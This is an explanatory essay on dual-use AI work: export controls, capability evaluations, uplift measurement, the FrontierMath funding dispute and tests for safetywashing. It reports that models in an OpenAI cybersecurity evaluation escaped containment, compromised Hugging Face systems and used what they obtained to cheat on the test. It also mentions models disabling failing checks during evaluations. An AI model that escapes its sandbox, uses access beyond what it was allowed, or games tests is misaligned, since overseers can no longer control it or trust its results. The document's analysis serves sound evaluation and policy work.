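# Dual-use AI research and evaluation: when should assistance be withdrawn?

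## What dual-use AI work is and what help can be withdrawn

Dual-use AI work is AI research, testing or engineering that can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. For example, someone might paste server code into an AI model and ask for a list of the security flaws. A defender would use the list to repair the code and an attacker would use it to break in, but both would word the request the same way. The company that runs the model has to decide whether to help, and it can't decide from the request alone.

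The term "dual-use" comes from export law. The US Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which control exports of dual-use items. Its *“Dual use” and other types of items subject to the EAR* defines these as items with civil uses as well as uses related to terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. The European definition, in EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, covers items, including software and technology, with both civil and military uses. People who work on AI use the term more loosely, counting ordinary crime as well as war among the harmful uses.

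### Ambiguity of purpose, result and activity

The code request is ambiguous in purpose, and whether helping does harm depends on who asks and why. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, calls many cyber capabilities "inherently dual-use" and expects firms to consider how their models help defenders. Defenders do benefit. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the systems in a US defence agency's AI Cyber Challenge found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. The systems found more vulnerabilities than they patched, though, and an attacker can exploit an unpatched one. Identity checks help here because a hospital's security team and an anonymous account pose different risks even when they make the same request.

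Identity checks do not resolve ambiguity of result, where one finding serves both safety and capability. For example, a tester might discover that a model solves far more problems when it can run its own code and correct its mistakes. Regulators could use that finding to see that the model is more dangerous than it looked, while the developer could use it to build a better product. Researchers dispute how much evaluations speed up development in practice. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that scores on safety benchmarks rise along with general capability, which lets a company pass off a stronger model as a safer one, a practice known as "safetywashing".

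Ambiguity of activity arises when the test itself is the risky act. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS's summary of OpenAI's preliminary account, the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test. The testers had a legitimate purpose, and vetting them more carefully would not have helped. The remedy for this kind of risk is better containment, or not running the test.

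### How a capability evaluation works

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as distinct from how it tends to behave. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) is the developers' own account of the practice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a government counterpart from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. An evaluation starts with a threat model and proceeds through tasks, elicitation and scoring to a report, and every step produces something that a developer or an attacker could reuse.

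A threat model is a written account of who might do what harm with the AI model, and what obstacles they currently face. For cyber attacks, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends setting out the "kill chain", the sequence of steps an attacker must complete, and revising it as the balance between attackers and defenders shifts. For biological weapons, experts look for bottlenecks, such as laboratory skills that a novice lacks. An attacker who read the threat model would learn which steps most people fail at and where a little help would be most useful.

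Testers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they use proxies: questions on related knowledge, harmless laboratory work, or "capture the flag" exercises on practice systems. The Frontier Model Forum describes assessments that vary in the resources they need. The least demanding compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model. A more demanding one tests a specific bottleneck skill, and the most demanding simulates a long stretch of an attack, with some participants using the model and others working without it.

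A set of hard tasks with automatic marking can also be used to train models. The International Network warns that models trained on a benchmark's contents may score higher than they would on unseen questions, and suggests keeping the questions or answers private. CSIS attributes the quick progress in cyber skills partly to training that favours whatever is easy to validate. Automatically marked hacking exercises are easy to validate, so they suit this kind of training.

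Elicitation is the prompting, tools and further training that bring out a model's best performance in a test. A model that fails under default settings may pass with clearer instructions or more time to reason, so a tester who skips elicitation may underestimate what the model can do. The International Network treats elicitation as an experiment in which testers change a setting, record the effect and try again. As a rule of thumb, they set aside two to five test items for first exploration, use 70–80% for tuning, and keep the remaining 20–30% unseen until the final run so that they don't tune the model to the questions on which they report.

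To assess dangerous capabilities, some developers keep "low-refusal" versions of a model for that purpose only, and may train them further in the capability of concern, according to the Frontier Model Forum. They do this because ordinary safety training hides abilities that even a poorly funded attacker could reach with a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) or basic extra training. The reasoning is sound, but this step probably leaves behind the most that can be reused for other purposes. A low-refusal model is close to what an attacker would want to build, and anyone who copies its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) can keep it permanently. Prompts and tools that raise a test score may also improve the product. The Forum advises assessors to work closely with post-training teams, who refine a model after its main training, so these techniques could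 easily reach the people who would use them in the product. It also recommends separating assessment duties from development duties, but its aim is to keep assessments objective, not to stop techniques from spreading.

Testers then run the model several times on each item, and a program, a human expert or another AI model scores the answers, often against a rubric that describes what each grade requires. The International Network wants evaluators to keep full logs, because an average score may not show whether the model searched for the answers online or disabled a failing check. In a dangerous domain, the log of a successful run is a worked solution that a developer could train on or an attacker could follow. The rubric needs protection too, because it describes what a correct answer contains.

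In the report, evaluators connect the scores to the threat model and argue that a bottleneck still holds or no longer does. Developers can use the report to find weaknesses to fix, but it may also show attackers which model to use for which step. CSIS recommends that developers disclose enough for auditors to check methods and limits, but leave out instructions that enable misuse. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI institutes store the plans for sensitive studies in access-controlled repositories before data collection begins. Under either arrangement, outsiders would have to take part of the evidence on trust.

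### Uplift

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the other tools available to them. Vaccaro and colleagues measure it as a ratio,

U = HAI / H,

where H is the performance of people with ordinary tools such as web search, and HAI is the performance of people who also have the model. Take an invented trial in which 10 of 50 participants complete a task with ordinary tools and 25 of 50 complete it with the model. Then H is 0.2, HAI is 0.5 and U is 2.5. A value of 1 would mean that the model added nothing.

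Their design also tests the model working alone. If it succeeded in 60% of attempts in the invented trial, working with people would have lowered its success rate to 50%, and the danger would lie in the model's own ability. They measure this with a second ratio, S = HAI / max(H, AI), which here is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. A value above 1 would mean that people and the model did better together than either did alone.

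The ratio U is 5 both for a rise from 1% to 5% and for a rise from 20% to 100%, though the second puts far more people in a position to do harm. When nobody in the control group succeeds, H is zero and U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a "novel-capability flag" that warrants the highest scrutiny. In a small trial, chance alone can trigger the flag. If 5% of people could do the task unaided, nobody in a control group of 20 would succeed about 36% of the time. They do ask for larger studies, with at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would worry a safety team, because they consider missing a dangerous model worse than a false alarm.

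CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. That does not mean they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If one in five people had succeeded unaided (a figure assumed for illustration), 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54% succeeded with the model, or U of roughly 2.7. A protocol is also only a document, and a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing the multistage work itself. That result does not rule out an effect, and models have improved since.

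Risk should be judged against what is already available, because refusing to supply something that any search engine returns inconveniences honest users and barely slows dishonest ones. The risk also depends on who gets the help. A state laboratory already has staff, money and materials, so a model may add little to one of its projects but get a novice past a serious obstacle. If the novice lacks everything else the project needs, however, the same model may help the laboratory more.

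If each model's safety is judged only against its predecessor, small gains in capability can add up to a large one. The Frontier Model Forum accepts modest gains over an earlier model without deeper testing when the new model seems far from a threshold of concern. But it notes that many developers may set in advance an amount of improvement, or a length of time, that triggers a fuller assessment anyway. That seems like the right fix, provided the developer measures improvement from a fixed baseline.

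### What help there is, and how it stops

Assistance is anything one party supplies to another's AI work. The table lists the main forms. Its last column matters most for deciding when to withdraw help, because stopping after delivery may achieve very little.

| Assistance | Who controls it | What the recipient keeps after a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | The developer, and cloud firms that resell access | Past answers and whatever they made possible |
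| Model weights | The developer, until it releases a copy | The whole model |
| Computing | Cloud providers; chip makers and sellers | Delivered chips and finished models |
| Expertise | The expert and the expert's employer | Whatever people have learned |
| Evaluation | The evaluator, and the developer who grants access | Findings, test sets and elicitation methods |
| Funding | Governments, foundations and investors | Results already paid for |
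| Permission | The licensing authority | Items received under the licence |

Evaluation is unusual among the entries in the table because each side helps the other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes an exchange in which a developer gives an outside evaluator access to a model, and the evaluator provides expertise and an independent check. Either side can end the exchange. Evaluators include private organisations and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Governments can also use licensing to restrict several other kinds of help in the table, whether or not the supplier agrees.

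A supplier can withdraw help in four degrees: refusing, narrowing, suspending or ending it. Refusing means never starting, as when an agency turns down a licence application. Narrowing means continuing to supply only some of the help. For example, a company might leave a customer's account open but block questions about pathogens, or keep a model's full cyber abilities for vetted defenders. Suspending means stopping all help for a time, with some expectation of resuming, and ending means stopping without that expectation. A suspension with no stated condition for resuming may last as long as a termination, and the recipient cannot plan for either outcome.

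### The machinery of export control

Export control is the most developed legal system for withholding technical help. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of goods, software and technology, and also has jurisdiction over many unlisted items. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* makes clear that being "subject to the EAR" does not by itself mean an item needs a licence. Whether it does depends on the item, its destination, the recipient and the intended use. Items specially designed for military use fall under a separate regime, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department runs. Under ITAR, training a foreign national to design a defence article counts as an export even inside the United States, according to staff guidance from Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory.

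The EAR have a similar rule for "deemed exports". When somebody in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country. Technology can be released through a conversation or by letting the person inspect an item that reveals it. BIS's *What is a deemed export?* lists universities and high-technology research institutions among the typical holders of deemed export licences. An AI laboratory with an international staff could therefore need a licence to discuss controlled technology at a meeting in its own building.

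An end-use rule instead depends on what the recipient will do, whatever the item is. The broadest one relevant here is *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. US persons need a licence to "support" the development or production of chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world, or of nuclear explosive devices or missiles in specified countries. Support includes any contract, service or employment, including financing, that the person knows may assist such work. BIS must deny the licence if the help would make a material contribution. It can also notify a person individually that an activity needs a licence, first orally and then in writing within two working days. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) describes the rule as a licensing requirement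 on "assistance", and notes that a 1994 executive order told the bureau to continue regulating such activities. The rule is the closest American export law comes to a general rule about when to stop helping. Export controls can also apply to particular AI models, as the US order of June 2026 did to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Two exclusions keep most open science outside the EAR. The first covers published technology and software, meaning unclassified material that is available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. It has a few exceptions, such as some encryption software. The second covers technology that arises from fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. Controlled technology that researchers are given for this work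 stays controlled.

The exclusions for published information and fundamental research fit AI safety testing poorly. Berkeley Lab warns its staff that signing a non-disclosure agreement about research, or letting a sponsor dictate which results they may publish, would bring the research under export control. Evaluators of unreleased models often work under confidentiality, and they have good reason not to publish dangerous findings. An evaluator who withholds such findings can therefore lose an exclusion that one who intends to publish everything would keep. Losing it creates a licence requirement only if the information is of a controlled kind and the rules require a licence for that recipient or destination. Publishing does not remove every restriction, because the eCFR text includes both exclusions in its provisions on advanced chips but not in its ban on supporting weapons work.

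### Five questions about a withdrawal

Export officials, AI companies and research funders use different words for much the same decision. Five questions make their decisions comparable.

1. What help was at stake? Cutting off a user's access and recalling a set of model weights are different undertakings, and the second may be impossible.
2. What triggered the stop? It might be a test score, a suspicious customer, an accident or a change in relations between two governments. Some triggers stand in a rule beforehand, and others turn up only in the explanation afterwards.
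3. Who decided? A supplier can usually stop on its own authority, while a government can compel a supplier who would rather go on.
4. On what evidence? A measured uplift supports a different decision from an unexplained warning, and a decision-maker who waits for proof of harm may wait until the help has done its damage.
5. How could the help be restored? The recipient needs to know what would have to change, who would check it, and whether anybody has a duty to look again.

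## Whether capability evaluations speed up AI development

An evaluator who measures what a model can do also gives its developer test questions, a score, and often the method that produced the score. Some people in AI safety worry that this help causes what they call acceleration, where powerful systems arrive before society is ready for them. If they are right, an evaluator should sometimes withhold a test, and a funder should sometimes refuse to pay for one. The size of the effect is hard to establish because nobody can rerun the past few years without the evaluations.

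### Four ways an evaluation could help developers

A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a common score, gives developers a target. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, a 2024 interview with the founder of the evaluation organisation METR, Filan gives the example of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that set the direction of a research field. A benchmark's effect on development largely depends on how often the developer can run it. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* saw no problem with a private benchmark that the evaluator applies only to new releases. However, a developer that can run the test at will can try it on many small experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score, a practice researchers call hill climbing.

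Defenders of benchmarks reply that AI companies already have their own internal tests and gain little from another. Barnes was less sure, and told Filan that she had not seen much evidence that the companies had really good internal benchmarks. OpenAI paid for a mathematics benchmark, which also suggests that it valued a hard test from outside, though it may have wanted a credible public score as much as a research tool.

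Automatically graded tasks can also be used to train models. The developer lets a model attempt a task many times, and training reinforces whatever the model did on the attempts that passed. CSIS gives this as part of its explanation for the fast progress in cyber skills. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has paid for many AI evaluations, asked in a 2025 call for proposals for tasks that would take world-class experts days. It preferred continuous grades to a simple pass or fail, and tasks that let the model get feedback and try again. Unfortunately, a team training a model would probably want tasks with the same features. The danger is limited because a benchmark usually holds far fewer tasks than training needs and covers only a small part of its field. A method for generating thousands of similar tasks would be more useful to a developer than the benchmark's own tasks.

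Developers could use elicitation methods from evaluations to improve their products. The evidence is old and suggests a modest effect. Barnes's group tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023 and forecast how quickly the public would find ways to get more out of it. Barnes told Filan that the public's discoveries were at the low end of the forecast, and that the larger gains came from OpenAI's own continued training. But funders now pay for work that is closer to product development. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy invites research on how much prompting, tools and fine-tuning improve a model, and on how the returns diminish as developers invest more in each. A product team could use the results to decide where to spend its money.

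Elicitation can also mean building a whole agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps. A forum post that The Nonlinear Library republished as audio criticizes benchmark grants for funding such work, citing OpenDevin, an open-source agent that does software development tasks from start to finish. Max Nadeau, presenting Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals, had acknowledged that grantees would put some effort into building a capable agent to show what existing models can do, but he expected most of the effort to go into measurement.

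Finally, evaluation results may attract investment. METR publishes a "time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task the model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In January 2026 Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia named the growth in time horizons as the one exponential curve to bet on. Assuming a doubling about every seven months, they projected that agents would reliably do a day's expert work by 2028 and a year's by 2034. Their essay shows that investors read METR's graph, but they might have invested just as much without it, because AI companies' products and revenue also give them reason to invest.

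### Christiano's argument for sharing

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano argued that the benefits of publishing such information are much larger than the harm from speeding up AI development. Christiano headed the Alignment Research Center at the time, and its evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR. He wanted evaluators to share tasks, results and frank descriptions of what agents do well and badly. He even favored sharing details of agent design that slightly improve on the best existing systems, when evaluators can't easily separate those details from the results.

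Christiano's case for the benefits rests on the danger of underestimating AI. A company that underrates its own model will spend too little on guarding it from theft, or may wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments respond to dangerous capabilities only if they know about them. Christiano thought realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by "tens of percent". He estimated that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration, but called this a wild guess.

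The more unusual part of the argument is about the cost. Suppose that work on agents speeds up AI progress by one day now. Some of that progress consists of easy improvements that somebody would otherwise have made later, when there was more money to spend, so later progress is a little slower than it would have been. Let r be the number of days that come back in this way, and v the value of a later day relative to a day now. The net effect is then

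r × v − 1.

Christiano guessed that r was 0.5. He set v at about 2, because safety researchers learn more from systems that resemble the dangerous ones and governments act more readily once AI is visibly powerful. With these values the net effect is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the acceleration does no net harm. But he accepted a range for r from 0 to 0.9, and with v at 2 the net effect runs from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8. Both numbers are guesses, so the formula clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it. Preliminary, unpublished work at the research group AI Impacts found no sign that a large advance in a technology slows the advances after it, which would put r near zero.

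By Christiano's own reasoning, r has probably fallen since 2023. He chose 0.5 for agents because companies were then spending billions on larger models and, he supposed, only millions on agents, which left many cheap improvements still to be found. He noted that r is lower in fields that already attract heavy investment, and agents are now such a field.

Christiano's other reasons for expecting a small effect depend less on the date. The people most eager to build AI quickly were already short of chips and trained staff, so extra enthusiasm would add little. People who work with models every day already know roughly what they can do, so a published evaluation mostly informs outsiders. He also doubted that evaluators would reveal much that developers wouldn't soon discover themselves. His example was chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Several people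 discovered it independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained the model.

### The comparison with Moore's law

In 2026 an evaluation researcher who had built one of the tasks in METR's suite argued that measuring general capability now did more harm than good. The researcher asked who uses METR's time-horizon graph. Sequoia used it to recommend investment, and an article in *The Atlantic* used it as evidence against an AI bubble. *The New York Times* reported that both optimists and people worried about catastrophe had seized on it. The researcher argued that people who use AI every day already have a fair idea of its abilities, so the graph mostly helps companies and investors, who gain from faster development while everyone else bears much of the risk. The researcher accepted that governments also learn from it, and considered this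 the best counter-argument.

The researcher then compared the graph with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular rate. Gordon Moore, who ran a chip company, was calling his law "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy" by 2000. Chip makers believed that rivals would keep to the curve, so each invested enough to keep to it too. A famous graph of AI progress could have the same effect, because every laboratory could use it to judge how fast it must move to avoid falling behind. This could happen even if no developer ever trained on METR's tasks.

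One good objection is that METR published the graph in March 2025, so it cannot have influenced the earlier models whose progress it recorded. Those models improved steadily before it was published, and larger training runs can explain much of that improvement. The graph could still have influenced later models. Good evidence of this would be that a laboratory used the graph to set a budget or a deadline. Investors' enthusiasm is only indirect evidence that one did.

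The graph has also been useful for safety. METR used an aggressive extrapolation of the trend to argue that further development after GPT-5.1 would pose low risk, for the threats it had studied, over the following six months. That kind of argument requires measuring general capability. The researcher did not want METR to close, but proposed shifting effort towards evaluations that imply how developers should build AI. For example, a test of whether people can monitor a model's reasoning rewards a developer for making the model easier to monitor. That preference seems sensible when an evaluator can choose between the two kinds of work, but a regulator setting a capability threshold still needs someone to measure capability.

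### Open Philanthropy's survey

In November 2023, Open Philanthropy published two requests for proposals (Cotra, 2023). One offered funding for benchmarks that test agents on difficult real-world tasks, and the other for studies and forecasts of the effects of language models. Ajeya Cotra, who led this work, expected it to shorten the time until superhuman AI, but she thought the benefits were larger. Good measurements could convince people that such systems were close, and could support rules that apply once a model reaches a given capability.

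She also worried about the "unilateralist's curse". When any one of several people can take an action alone, the most optimistic of them is likely to take it, even if most of the others think it harmful. To check that she was not the lone optimist, she wrote to 47 relatively senior people, including academics, company staff and policy specialists, who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI. She sent them a page on the risks and benefits and a four-page draft of the plan, and asked whether running it would be positive or negative, leaving aside what else she might do with her time.

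Thirty people replied, or 64%, and *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* gives their answers:

| Overall view | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Their first instincts were less settled. Sixteen liked the idea at once and 11 felt torn. Twenty-five rated the independence of their own views at four or five out of five.

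Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 Cotra asked would still have been in favour. The choice of people is a bigger weakness. Cotra selected them herself and tried to represent the main schools of thought, but she worked for a major funder of their field and the survey was not anonymous. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that an independent party should have run it. Cotra also disclosed that she was married to one of the respondents, Christiano. Their marriage made ARC Evals ineligible for the money.

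The written comments are more useful than the totals for deciding what to fund. Oliver Habryka leaned positive, but his answer depended on how much frontier agent research the grants would pay for. He thought fine-tuning runs below about $1 million seemed acceptable, but not a $5 million run to train leading models on many game environments. Jonathan Uesato supported the plan and was even more confident about tests of dangerous capabilities, because they are less directly tied to advancing AI in general. Nate Soares had no idea whether it would help. He feared that evaluations would give a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for responding to dangerous results.

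Soares's objection concerns the benefits of capability evaluations, about which there is now some evidence. According to Open Philanthropy, government institutes in Britain and the United States used several benchmarks from the 2023 programme to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. So the grants did produce tests that governments wanted. But this doesn't show whether a bad result would have stopped either release, which was the question that troubled Soares.

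### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems built by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. Epoch had them sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email or write them up in online editors, because leaked problems could end up in a model's training data. Many of the mathematicians did not know that OpenAI, which would likely have used any leaked problems, was paying for the work and already had the problems.

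Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes how OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems that form the core of the benchmark, after the investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot. OpenAI owns these problems and can see them and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. Rival developers therefore had to accept scores on a test that one competitor owned and could study.

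Epoch disclosed the arrangement in stages. Before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, it asked OpenAI for permission to name it as a sponsor. OpenAI agreed only shortly before 20 December, when it presented its o3 model. A revised version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its support that day, but Epoch still did not say who owned the problems or could see them. In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained publicly that contributors had not been told about the arrangement. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, then apologised. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. Epoch AI later added that it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and should have done so more systematically.

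The promise about training was weak. Besiroglu said there was a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not use the materials in model training, which left other uses open. A company can avoid training on a problem and still use it to compare experimental models (the hill climbing described above), or study the written solutions to design a better grader for mathematical reasoning. OpenAI's own statement went further. According to *bruce's Shortform*, someone called Nat at OpenAI said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all, and had not trained on data derived from the benchmark or aimed at it. The statement is plausible, partly because little time passed between the creation of the problems and the announcement of o3, but it covers only two models and outsiders could not check it.

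The holdout set was supposed to provide a check, but Epoch had not finished it when OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%. Earlier models had scored below 2%. Open Philanthropy repeated the figure and noted that OpenAI had run the test itself, with access to the benchmark and much more computing per question. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the score was genuine, but said that Epoch could not vouch for it before testing the model on unseen problems.

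FrontierMath is poor evidence that evaluations speed up AI development, since nothing here establishes that OpenAI gained any capability from it. It is better evidence about who gets to decide whether to assist a developer. Some contributors might have refused to help if they had known who would receive their solutions, but the secrecy denied them that choice. The known terms also gave Epoch no stated way to end OpenAI's access if OpenAI broke its verbal promise. By then, ending access would have achieved little, because OpenAI already had most of the solutions. Epoch accepted a further commission from OpenAI for harder problems and promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they agreed to take part.

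### The capability-correlation test

A funder could try to avoid speeding up AI development by paying only for tests that measure safety and not general ability. Safetywashing, the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress, makes benchmark labels unreliable, and *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to check them.

They began with a table B, in which each row is a model and each column is an ordinary capability benchmark, such as mathematics or reading comprehension. They rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counts for more merely because its scores are more spread out. Then they found the first principal component, PC1. This is the set of weights that spreads the models out as much as possible along a single line. Multiplying a model's row by those weights gives its general capability score:

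capability score of model i = (B · PC1)ᵢ

Finally, they compared this score with the safety benchmark under examination:

capabilities correlation = corr(capability score, safety score), taken across models

The correlation used is Spearman's, which compares rank orders. It is 100% if the models rank in the same order on capability and safety, and −100% if one order is the exact reverse of the other.

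Here is an invented example with five models and two capability benchmarks.

| Model | Maths | Reading | Capability score | Truthfulness quiz | Jailbreaks resisted | Weapons questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 35 | −1.67 | 41 | 60 | 25 |
| B | 30 | 30 | −1.39 | 45 | 72 | 33 |
| C | 40 | 50 | 0.00 | 52 | 55 | 48 |
| D | 50 | 65 | 1.17 | 50 | 70 | 61 |
| E | 60 | 70 | 1.89 | 63 | 58 | 74 |

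PC1 gives two positively correlated benchmarks the same weight, 1/√2. Model A is 1.41 standard deviations below the mean in maths and 0.95 below it in reading, so its capability score is −(1.41 + 0.95)/√2, or about −1.67. The truthfulness quiz ranks the models in almost the same order as the capability score, with only C and D swapped. The quiz's correlation with the capability score is 90%, so a developer could raise the quiz score just by building a more capable model. The correlation for resisting jailbreaks is −30%, which suggests that this test measures something other than capability.

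Ren and colleagues ran the real test on 26 chat models, and separately on 27 base models, which have not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant. One component accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models' capability scores. To judge what counts as a high correlation, they noted that scores on the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams correlate at 81.5%, and that their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. They called anything below 40% low. These were some of the results for the chat models of 2024:

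| Benchmark | What it was meant to test | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervising AI on long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting misuse | −31.4% |
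| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |

"Safetywashing" (Ren et al., 2024) found that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined tracked general capability closely. Small choices in scoring made a large difference. For example, two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had very different correlations with general capability. The correlation was 95.5% for the Brier score, which also rewards a model for being right, and 20.1% for the other measure.

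One objection is that the test's results reflect the models tested more than the benchmark. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so capability and safety scores could rise together even if neither caused the other. The results for base models partly answer this objection. These models have not had the assistant training that includes most safety work, yet TruthfulQA scores still had a 69.7% correlation with capability among them. But the figures are out of date, because developers have changed their training methods and most of these models are obsolete. Ren and colleagues recommended repeating the measurement as training changes.

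Later work on honesty shows how much a benchmark's measured correlation with capability can vary. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to separate honesty from accuracy by checking whether a model's statements match its own beliefs, so that an honest mistake does not count as a lie. The announcement, *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems*, says that honesty is not highly correlated with capability. A later forum analysis, *Smarter models lie less*, found that more capable models lied less on the same benchmark, although the relationship was not strong. In a discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, another reader argued that the scoring had exaggerated a negative correlation, and suggested measuring honest answers as a share of honest answers and lies, excluding evasive ones. The developers replied that an appendix included something similar. A funder who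 relied on a single correlation would have to choose among these versions.

### Why the test cannot sort dangerous-capability evaluations

The last column of the invented table has a correlation of 100%, because the more capable models answer more of the weapons questions. If the scoring is reversed so that a higher number means a safer model, the correlation becomes −100%. Ren and colleagues did this for the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, and found correlations of −87.5%, −81.1% and −86.0%.

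The conclusion that such benchmarks are not prone to safetywashing is correct, because a company can't advertise a more capable model as safer when its weapons knowledge has increased. That doesn't settle whether the test helps the company build a stronger model. A dangerous-capability test is meant to track the relevant capability, so its strong correlation is no reason to withhold it. The correlation is negative because of how the test is scored, so the minus sign is no reason to release it either.

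Whether a capability evaluation speeds up AI development depends on who holds the test and what they do with it. If an evaluator publishes one copy of a hacking test with full solutions and keeps an identical copy on a locked computer, both copies correlate equally with capability, but developers can train models only on the published one. A safety team can use the weapons questions to check that it has removed hazardous knowledge from a model, but one contributor to that benchmark has worried that somebody could use them to add it. An evaluator has to assess these risks case by case, looking at the tasks, who will receive them and on what terms.

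### What evaluators and funders can do

Keeping the tasks private is the most direct protection against a developer training on them. Open Philanthropy requires grantees to keep a representative part of each benchmark private and to measure how far scores on it differ from scores on the public part. A large gap would suggest that models had learned the public questions. Privacy works best when the evaluator also runs the test, at agreed times, and returns only a score, though the developer may still see the questions when they pass through its servers. Privacy also hides mistakes, because outsiders can't find errors in a test they can't read. Barnes told Filan about data sets that people had used to support strong claims even though about a fifth of the answers seemed wrong. Independent experts should therefore check a private test before anyone relies on it.

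Delaying results is a weaker measure, and it suits some results better than others. Withholding an elicitation method for six months delays its use at most until somebody else discovers it, which for chain of thought would have taken about two months. Withholding a warning about a dangerous model for six months leaves people six months less to prepare. It makes more sense to publish the score promptly and hold back the method. ARC Evals did roughly this in August 2023, when it described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude without releasing transcripts or the details of its agents. Christiano thought that ARC Evals should eventually share much more. Investors would still learn the score, and a delay short enough to keep it useful to governments would not prevent that.

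An evaluator can also restrict reuse by contract. After FrontierMath, the minimum is a written agreement that covers testing experimental models and designing graders as well as training. It should also say who may see the solutions and let the evaluator name its sponsor from the start. One FrontierMath contributor doubted that even a written promise would reassure anyone, since outsiders could hardly tell whether the company had kept it. Another participant replied that it would at least expose the company to legal action if an employee revealed a breach. Informal norms are weaker still. The developers of the bias benchmark BBQ presented one part of it as a comparison, not a measure of bias, yet Google DeepMind reported scores on that part as evidence of safety, according to Ren and colleagues.

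The remaining choice is to decline the work, which makes most sense when the developer would receive tasks and solutions it could not easily get elsewhere and the public would learn little from the result. Refusing achieves less if the developer can hire another team. It also carries a risk if it keeps the public ignorant of AI capabilities, which Christiano argued could itself end in catastrophe. Habryka's answer to the survey implies that funders can decline part of a proposal by paying for a test but not for a large training run to go with it. It is best to decide before delivery, because an evaluator can reverse a refusal if the developer later offers better terms but cannot take back solutions the developer has already read.

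## Testing models for biological weapons knowledge under US export law

US export law can stop an evaluation that both the developer and the evaluator want to carry out. To find out whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers try to get weapons-related information out of it. If they succeed, they have the kind of information that export controls exist to contain, and an American tester may need a government licence to show it to a British colleague in the same office. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may therefore be making such weapons more likely.

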